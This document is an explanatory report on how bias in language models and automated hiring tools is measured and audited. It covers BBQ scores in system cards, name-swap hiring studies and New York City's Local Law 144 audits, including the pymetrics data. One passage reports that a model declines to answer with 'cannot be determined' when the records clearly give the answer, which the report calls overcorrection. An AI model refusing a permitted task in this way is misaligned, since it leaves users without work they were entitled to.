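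Pairing also makes the statistics more powerful, because only the pairs in which the decision changed are informative. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applications each. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. For each application, the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the white applicant got an interview in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant did in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The standard test for paired decisions, McNemar's test, uses those same two counts, b and c:

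**χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)**

Here the result is 509² ÷ 1,396, or 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

A small overall gap can conceal many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, but it decided differently for the two applicants in a pair 15% of the time. Some of those differences may be unrelated to race, since a model may react arbitrarily to any new name. Researchers could check this by replacing one white name with another and counting how many decisions change.

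A name-swap test also works only if the model recognises the group being signalled. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) signalled applicants' race through names, memberships and, for some groups, languages, then asked four models to identify the group. The models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended in at least 98.5% of answers, but Native American applicants in only 48% and white applicants in 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A model that treats Native American applicants the same as others in such a test may do so only because it has not recognised them.

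### What developers publish

A developer usually reports its tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists BBQ and political bias as its bias evaluations. OpenAI also reported BBQ accuracy for GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives these BBQ results:

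| Model | Accuracy, disambiguated | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | 100% | −0.91% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 100% | −2.00% | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 1.77% | 0.55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | −1.84% | 0.10% |

Three of the four models score at or near the maximum on BBQ's ambiguous questions, so this half of the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. Their bias scores on these questions are close to zero partly because they almost never guess. Claude Sonnet 5 guessed on only 1.4% of them, but if Anthropic used BBQ's original formula, about seven in ten of those guesses fitted a stereotype.

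The models have more room for improvement on disambiguated questions, where the text contains the answer. Claude Sonnet 5 got more than a quarter of them wrong. The other three models have negative bias scores. Anthropic explains that Mythos 5.1's negative score means the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype. If all of Claude Opus 5's errors were "cannot be determined" answers, and half of the right answers fitted a stereotype, it would have been right on about 402 of every 500 questions whose answer fitted a stereotype and 419 of every 500 whose answer contradicted one.

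This may be overcorrection, and it can be unhelpful. For example, if a manager asks which of two employees missed a deadline and the records clearly show it was the older one, a model that declines to answer avoids a stereotype but fails at the task.

The scores also apply to a particular set-up. Anthropic ran BBQ without the system prompt, the standing instructions used in its own chatbot, and switched off extended reasoning where possible. An employer that builds a hiring tool on the model would add its own instructions. Anthropic also updated its method for running BBQ before this release, so scores for older models differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Anthropic says scores closer to zero are better but sets no maximum acceptable score.

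Some developers and governments now count political even-handedness as a measure of bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated test of whether a model treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality. The version in its September 2026 system card uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and a Claude model grades the responses. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the prompts, down from 5.1%. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order barring US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI (Fortune, 2025). A developer's effort to reduce racial bias could therefore count against it as political bias. The even-handedness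 score cannot settle that dispute, because a model can help both sides of an argument equally well and still treat job applicants differently by race. The grader is also a Claude model, so it may miss biases it shares with the model it grades.

### Do the tests measure bias?

A good score is meaningful only if the test has construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several parts, including whether a test covers the whole concept (content validity), agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and predicts related outcomes (predictive validity). Bias tests for language models have had problems with all three.

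Some older benchmarks contained items that made little sense. Many of them compared two sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype, and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks and found that the share of items free of the problems they identified ranged from 0% to 58%. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, list typos, missing words and mismatched groups among the flaws. For example, an item might compare a sentence about Ethiopians with one about Catholics, and a model's preference between them would reveal little about its bias against either group. Another item, which gave the 2021 paper its title, is about an exchange student who likes Norwegian salmon, and it is hard to see how a wrong answer would harm anyone.

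Better test items would not solve the problem if different measures of bias disagree. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared two types of bias metric for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. An *intrinsic* metric measures, for example, whether the numbers for "engineer" are closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman". An *extrinsic* metric measures errors in a task that uses the embeddings, such as detecting hate speech or working out whom a pronoun refers to. They trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish with varying amounts of bias and found no reliable correlation between the two types of metric. Developers therefore could not assume that reducing bias in the embeddings also reduced it in the task.

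That study predates today's chatbots, but current metrics for generated text have similar problems. Truong and colleagues compared three that are supposed to detect stereotyping:

- *Marked Persons* counts the words that distinguish descriptions of a marginalised group from those of a dominant one.
- *Counterfactual Sentiment Bias* changes the group in a prompt and uses another model to compare how positive the responses are.
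- *Psycholinguistic Norms* looks up words in a dictionary that rates their emotional content.

The three measures give results on different scales, and nobody has established how to compare or combine them. Each can miss harmful text. For example, a patronising compliment sounds positive, so a sentiment model may rate it as favourable treatment. None has a threshold for an acceptable result, so a developer could report whichever one makes its model look best.

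### Do scores predict behaviour in realistic tasks?

Lum and colleagues tested predictive validity most directly. In *Bias in Language Models: Beyond Trick Tests and Toward RUTEd Evaluation* (2024), they compared standard tests of gender bias about occupations with three longer, more realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product and preparing exercises for people learning English. They adapted the same measures to both settings so that any disagreement would not just reflect different definitions of bias. The standard tests did not predict the results of the longer tasks. The model that looked least biased in the standard tests was also the least biased in the longer tasks only about as often as expected by chance.

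Keita and colleagues cite two other comparisons with similar results. Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025) compared three tasks and found that bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions but most pronounced in advice on salary negotiation. Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models that passed explicit tests of bias still showed stereotypes when comparing two candidates.

One explanation is that training has taught models to avoid obviously prejudiced statements without removing the associations behind them. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked the models about the writer.

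The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. In hypothetical criminal cases, they convicted those speakers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard English. They sentenced speakers of African American English to death 27.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for speakers of standard English. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive but did not reduce the prejudice based on dialect.

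The study tested models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But it showed that someone whose speech marks them as Black can face discrimination even if nobody tells the model their race. BBQ cannot detect this because it names the group in every question. Measures of harmful language can discriminate in the same way. Truong and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that toxicity measures flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content because they ignored dialect.

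Realistic context can also bring back a bias that a developer seems to have removed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks started from hiring tests where a simple instruction not to discriminate had seemed to work. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates, appeared in leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

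A gap of 12 points would mean 120 more interviews for one group if each had 1,000 equally qualified applicants. A developer who had tested only the simple prompt would have reported almost no gap. Karvonen and Marks then located the model's internal signals associated with race and gender and neutralised them while the model was running. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below one, which suggests that developers can do better than adding an instruction to the prompt.

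Giving a model less context can also increase bias. Adappanavar and colleagues tested four small open models on emergency triage and decisions about opioid painkillers, using real hospital records with the patient's stated race and gender changed. They gave each model full records, shorter ones, or only the patient's age and main complaint. Most models' fairness scores worsened significantly when the records were shorter. A hospital that tested a model on complete records might therefore overestimate its fairness for patients who have just arrived, because staff know little about them.

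The common lesson is to test a model with the instructions and information it will have in use. The deployer usually controls these, so a developer's tests cannot replace the deployer's own.

### Results from 2026

Newer models can still be biased. Gao and colleagues' hiring test covered models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Some of the results are shown below, in percentage points. Positive figures mean the model favoured white or male applicants, and negative figures mean it favoured Black or female applicants.

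| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured white or male applicants. Every later model either slightly favoured Black applicants or showed no significant racial gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

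Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 first overcorrected the earlier bias and then brought some models closer to neutral. That fits the pattern at OpenAI, where the racial gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 across three models. But they did not examine the training, and one model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation. They also used short applications and one-word answers, with hidden reasoning switched off in the newest OpenAI model. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps, which gives some reason to suspect that longer, more realistic prompts would produce different figures.

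The direction of the bias can also depend on what a researcher asks for. Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 anonymised résumés into applications from women and men of six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills identical. Five models, acting as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each applicant. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were several years old by then.

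All five models estimated higher average salaries for men in both roles, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. A researcher may therefore conclude that recent models tend to favour women or men, depending on whether they look only at interview invitations or only at salaries. The two studies used different applications and mostly different models, so they do not prove that any one model favours women for interviews and men on salary, but they show why a single test of hiring bias is not enough.

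Keita and colleagues' design also shows how easily a test can measure something besides gender. The men's applications had words such as "decisive" where the women's had words such as "empathetic". To separate the effects, they ran another experiment on 300 résumés, using the same descriptions in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns alone still raised the estimated salary in three of four models when the models were given an ordinary recruiter's role, but in only one when they were given a senior expert's role. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Employers should care about both effects, because real applicants and referees describe men and women differently, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

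*Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a related split in summaries of résumés. The facts in a summary stayed stable when the applicant's name changed, and bias was concentrated in the evaluative language. It warns that a company could exploit this by auditing only the factual parts. If one applicant is described as "solid" and another as "exceptional", a recruiter may favor the second even when the facts in the two summaries match.

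Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable bias when they changed only the names on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage. They preregistered the study, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Switching between rating applicants individually and ranking them against each other affected the results about as much as changing the names did. The study is evidence against the large, uniform biases that early studies reported, but it doesn't rule out small gaps or bias in other tasks.

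### Defining the harm before choosing the test

Truong and colleagues argue that many of these problems arise because researchers start building a test before deciding exactly what unfairness they want to measure. They propose that researchers first answer three questions:

1. What benefit or harm does the output cause?
2. Which characteristics should make no difference to it?
3. Which characteristics can justify a difference?

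A system is fair if people who are alike in the characteristics that can justify a difference (d) have the same chances of benefit and harm, whatever their characteristics that should not matter (s). In symbols, F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d), where F is the distribution of the benefit or harm b, and s and s′ are any two values of the characteristics that should not matter. Demographic parity is the special case in which nothing justifies a difference. Equal opportunity is the case in which b is a favourable decision and only being qualified can justify a difference.

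For a tool that summarises résumés, the benefit might be a recruiter's invitation to interview, the irrelevant characteristics might be race and sex, and the relevant one might be experience in the job. BBQ would be a poor test of this tool because it doesn't measure who is invited. A better test would change the names on applications the employer has received, have the tool summarise them, give recruiters the summaries and record whom they invite. This would cost more and, as an experiment, still wouldn't measure what happened to real applicants.

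The framework makes disagreements explicit but cannot settle them. For example, two employers might disagree about whether a career gap can justify a lower rating, and women may have more gaps because they more often care for children. Somebody also has to decide how much unfairness is tolerable. Truong and colleagues suggest that offensive output 1% of the time might be acceptable in a general-purpose chatbot but not in one for mental health support.

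Statistical tests don't settle that choice either. In Adappanavar and colleagues' scoring system, for example, a model gets a perfect score on a metric if an initial test finds no significant difference between groups. The opioid test had 273 cases and the triage test had 1,020, so a model that is equally biased on both might score better on the opioid test because smaller tests miss more real gaps.

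### What cheap tests are useful for

Developers can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that BBQ can detect regressions, even if it is useless for ranking models that all score close to 100%. They release new models every few months, and repeating a full experiment with recruiters or doctors for each one would take too long. BBQ is easy to run and has known answers. If a new model's accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 100% to 90%, its developer would know something had gone wrong and could investigate before release.

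This works only for problems that the test covers. A model's BBQ score could stay at 100% while its treatment of dialect or its salary advice got worse. BBQ is also based on stereotypes relevant to English speakers in the US, so it would be poor at detecting bias in a model that people use in Hindi. Its questions have been public since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them and learned the expected answers.

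Developers could make regression tests more informative while keeping their cost low. They could keep some questions secret, rerun old models whenever they change the method, and publish both accuracy and bias scores, as Anthropic does. They could also add a few hundred name-swapped versions of tasks that customers commonly perform. With 500 pairs, though, they could easily miss a 3-point gap. If the decision changed in 15% of pairs, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, a 3-point gap would mean about 45 changes in one direction and 30 in the other. McNemar's test statistic would then be 2.6, below the 3.84 needed for significance. With 24,024 pairs, Gao and colleagues could detect a gap a quarter of that size.

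## Hiring data and New York City's compulsory bias audits

Tests on invented applications show how a hiring tool might treat people, but finding out whom it actually recommended requires records of its use. Employers and their software vendors hold those records and have little reason to share them. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that in July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Few employers have published an audit. The largest independent study of real hiring records suggests that the calculation the city prescribes can miss large gaps between groups.

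### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion in the city. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The law imposes these duties on employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease their tools from vendors.

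The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. For example, if an employer combines a tool's score with two other criteria, the law covers the tool when the score counts for 40% of the decision and the others for 30% each, but not when all three count equally.

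For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates impact ratios separately for the two sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. In the city's own example, a tool selected 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

The lowest ratio in that example is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 who applied. They make up less than 1% of the applicants, and an auditor may omit the ratio for any group that is less than 2% of the data. The summary must then include a justification for the omission, along with the group's size and selection rate.

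Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor compares *scoring rates*, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the top 200 scorers are 150 people from one group and 50 from the other, and the employer interviews only those 200, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

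The published summary must include the number of applicants, the rates and impact ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### What the law leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, as long as doing so does not break other laws against discrimination.

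People often apply the four-fifths rule to the published ratios, but a ratio above or below 0.8 does not determine whether an employer broke the law. In a federal disparate-impact case, even after evidence of a gap is presented, the employer can still show that its selection method is related to the job and necessary for the business.

New York's audit covers only that first step. It does not have to examine whether the tool predicts who will do the job well, or whether a less discriminatory tool exists. A tool that picked candidates at random would score well on impact ratios if enough people applied, while a good test of a skill the job requires might score poorly. The audit also does not report error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the tool rejects qualified people more often in one group than in another.

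The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so employers do not have to check for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites an interview and document study which found that industry lobbying helped shape both this omission and the law's definition of a covered tool.

### Who has published an audit

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices telling candidates about the tools, although surveys suggest that hiring software is common.

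These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool has too little influence on hiring to be covered. Two employers could use identical software and have different obligations because one gives its score more weight. An employer could also have commissioned an audit and kept it private to reduce its legal risk, or posted it where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

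Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bias audits. At $1,500 a day, the maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published audit gives potential plaintiffs evidence, and no federal rule protects an employer that publishes a bad result in good faith.

This makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. That could mean hiring tools rarely produce large gaps, or that employers with large gaps tend not to publish. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing discrimination because of how it is designed.

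### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits between July 2023 and November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The reports came from 31 organisations and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, even though the law requires a new audit every year that the employer keeps using the tool.

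At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding because one audit can report 23 ratios. If 4% of all ratios were below 0.8 and scattered at random, about 60% of such audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. In the rest, both the disadvantaged group and the comparison group varied.

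In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they greatly outnumbered those who did. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could change each result. If a group has a<sub>app</sub> known applicants, of whom the tool selected a<sub>sel</sub>, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

**a<sub>sel</sub> ÷ (a<sub>app</sub> + x) and (a<sub>sel</sub> + x) ÷ (a<sub>app</sub> + x)**

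The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all. In the city's example, the sex or race of 250 people is unknown, so the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170 ÷ 640 (27%) to 420 ÷ 640 (66%). Their impact ratio, published as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

With these limits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. If they have the same mix of race and sex as the known applicants, the share falls to 28%. Auditors could narrow the limits by publishing the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown, which the law does not require.

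The law allows audits to use test data instead of data from real applicants if an employer lacks enough records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor gave fictional applicants random scores generated by a computer. If the sample is large enough, random scores will produce similar rates for every group whether or not the tool is biased.

Even when an audit uses real data, the data may come from other employers. An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of its use elsewhere. One that has used it can rely on pooled data if it contributes its own records, even if they are a tiny share of the total. Gerchick and colleagues found apparently identical results in reports from different companies, including JetBlue, Pfizer and the bank Citizens, all for tools from the vendor HireVue. A JetBlue applicant could not tell from the company's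 report how much of the data came from JetBlue.

### How the city has enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. It relied mainly on complaints, which was unlikely to work well because candidates rarely know whether an employer uses a covered tool or how much weight the employer gives the result. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports that the department received only two complaints in two years.

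In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". State auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

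The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had chosen the companies from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The state's findings therefore suggest that even employers that had tried to comply often fell short, but they don't cover employers that published no audit.

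The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, check audits more closely and monitor whether employers renew them each year. But it said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, research why complaints were so rare, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

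WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a department with a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new leader, Samuel Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department could therefore become much more active, but Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions. The number of employers that publish audits would be a better sign of progress than the department's budget.

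### Four million applications to pymetrics positions

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still use the calculation the city prescribes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* shows what such a calculation can miss. The paper uses records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software assessed applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

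Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average. With about 2,400 applications per position, an employer was unlikely to consider applicants who were not recommended.

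This design can produce bias even though the games do not ask about race. A model that selects people who resemble current employees may favour traits more common in the groups the employer has already hired. But pymetrics knew of the risk and aimed to remove bias from every model before use.

Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had published similar results.

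The study then tested each position separately for gaps that were both large and statistically significant. After correcting for multiple tests, it found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 (10.6%) of the 772 positions with enough data. Without the correction, it would have found adverse impact in 136 (17.6%).

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
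| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The affected positions were a small share of the total but attracted many applicants. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured racial group, another 11,513 applications would have been recommended. That is 29 for every 100 applications from Black people to those positions, so the gaps there were much larger than the gap of about six percentage points in the pooled rates.

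Chance does not explain this pattern well. Comparing each group with the best-performing group will produce some gaps by chance, but white applicants should be affected too. Only four of the 877 positions tested for white applicants showed adverse impact against them.

The results were similar for men and women of the same race, except that about 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, while the equivalent figure for Black men was 35%. Overall comparisons of men and women found little adverse impact, with 1.75% of positions showing it against women and one position showing it against men.

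### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor's tool screens 500 Black and 500 white applicants for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio, Black | Impact ratio, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Sales assistant | 250 (50%) | 325 (65%) | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Both jobs pooled | 550 (55%) | 525 (52.5%) | 0.95 | 1.00 |

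The tool fails the four-fifths rule for Black applicants to the analyst job and for white applicants to the sales assistant job, but the two gaps almost cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Black applicants who want to be analysts are still at a disadvantage, because it doesn't help them that the tool selects Black applicants at a higher rate for the sales assistant job.

Pooling results across jobs can also hide a gap that runs in only one direction. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of all warehouse applicants, but for an office job it recommends 50% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants choose the warehouse and 800 of 1,000 white applicants choose the office, the tool recommends 69% of Black applicants overall and 56% of white applicants. It appears to favour Black applicants in the pooled figures, although it recommends them at the same rate as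 white applicants for the warehouse and at half the rate for the office.

The first example also explains an apparent contradiction in the pymetrics study. The pooled selection rates give an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, but the study's tables report 0.839. The tables average the results across positions, apparently comparing each group with the most selected group in each position, since they give white applicants a ratio of 0.962. Pooled rates would give white applicants a ratio of exactly 1, because their overall rate was the highest. In the example above, averaging the two jobs gives 0.83 for Black applicants and 0.88 for white applicants, compared with pooled ratios of 0.95 and 1.00. Both methods are arithmetically correct, but when results are averaged across positions, an advantage in one job does not cancel a disadvantage in another.

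Even that average can hide bad results. The study also grouped positions by occupation:

| Occupation | Positions tested | Average impact ratio, Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 64 | 0.94 | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 41 | 0.83 | 7.3% |
| Business and financial operations | 115 | 0.83 | 13.9% |
| Management | 34 | 0.87 | 14.7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 0.81 | 16.7% |
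| Legal | 11 | 0.82 | 18.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | 8 | 0.65 | 25.0% |

Only architecture and engineering has an average below 0.8, and its 25% is just two positions. An auditor who looked only at the averages would have had no reason to investigate computing jobs, where one in six positions showed adverse impact.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* points out that US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, but New York City's example audit seems to pool jobs together. The example describes a vendor that gives the auditor records from several employers, and it presents one set of impact ratios for all of them. The pymetrics models could have done well in such an audit.

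Pooling is still useful because many positions attract too few applicants to test reliably on their own. An auditor could report the pooled result alongside the number of positions tested, the number that failed, and the share of each group's applications that went to the failing positions. This would take little extra work, since the vendor already has the records.

### What the pymetrics data cannot show

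About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The study tested a position for a group only if enough applicants had reported their race, which excluded more than half of the 1,746 positions from the analysis for Black applicants. The 10.6% is therefore a share of only the positions tested. If none of the untested positions had a problem, the share of all positions would be 4.7%.

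The researchers expect they undercounted the people and positions affected. The totals are likely too low, since some of the missing applicants must be Black or Asian and some untested positions probably had gaps. The percentages could be too high or too low, because people who report their race may differ from those who do not.

The data also contain no measure of how well people would have done the job, so the study can show that a model recommended fewer Black applicants, but not whether it rejected people who were better qualified than those it recommended. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory models at a similar cost. Adverse impact may justify an investigation, but it does not establish that an employer broke the law.

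The harm to applicants is also partly inferred, because the researchers did not see whom employers interviewed or hired. Some clients sorted scores into three or five categories instead of two, and a recruiter could in principle consider someone the model had not recommended. The study covers games from one vendor, pymetrics, up to 2022, when another company bought it, so the figures may not apply to software that reads résumés or to newer tools.

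### Rejection by every employer

If many employers use one vendor, the same person may fail at all of them, and no comparison between groups can detect this. In the same data, the study found 42 models that served positions at more than one company, so an applicant could apply to two employers and receive the same score from the same model. The outputs of different models also tended to agree, because the models used the same stored game results, which applicants could replace only after 330 days.

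Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, or about 20 people. Both rates were higher than they would have been if each model had decided independently. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce.

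They also asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people apply to far fewer than 495 jobs. In simulated applications to a plausible range of positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent. A vendor could satisfy the four-fifths rule in every position and still leave some people with no recommendations at all.

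### Who does the audit, and what they can see

New York City requires an independent auditor who has not helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor also cannot work for the employer or vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses the auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for harsh findings may lose business. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that passed tools on various standards, including in audits where demographic data was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

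An independent auditor also needs enough information, but the law does not specify what access an auditor must have. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. Auditors told them they often struggled to get the data they needed. An auditor who receives only a table of totals can check the arithmetic but cannot break the results down by position.

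Researchers have examined pymetrics in three ways, which shows how much access matters.

| Examination | Relationship to pymetrics | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company analysis (2023) | Company researchers | Selection rates across all applications | No gap large enough to prompt scrutiny |
| External audit (2021) | Outside researchers, with company funding and co-authors | Seven models | Training limited adverse impact |
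| *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) | Outside researchers, under a data agreement | Every position with enough data | Adverse impact in 10.6% of positions against Black applicants |

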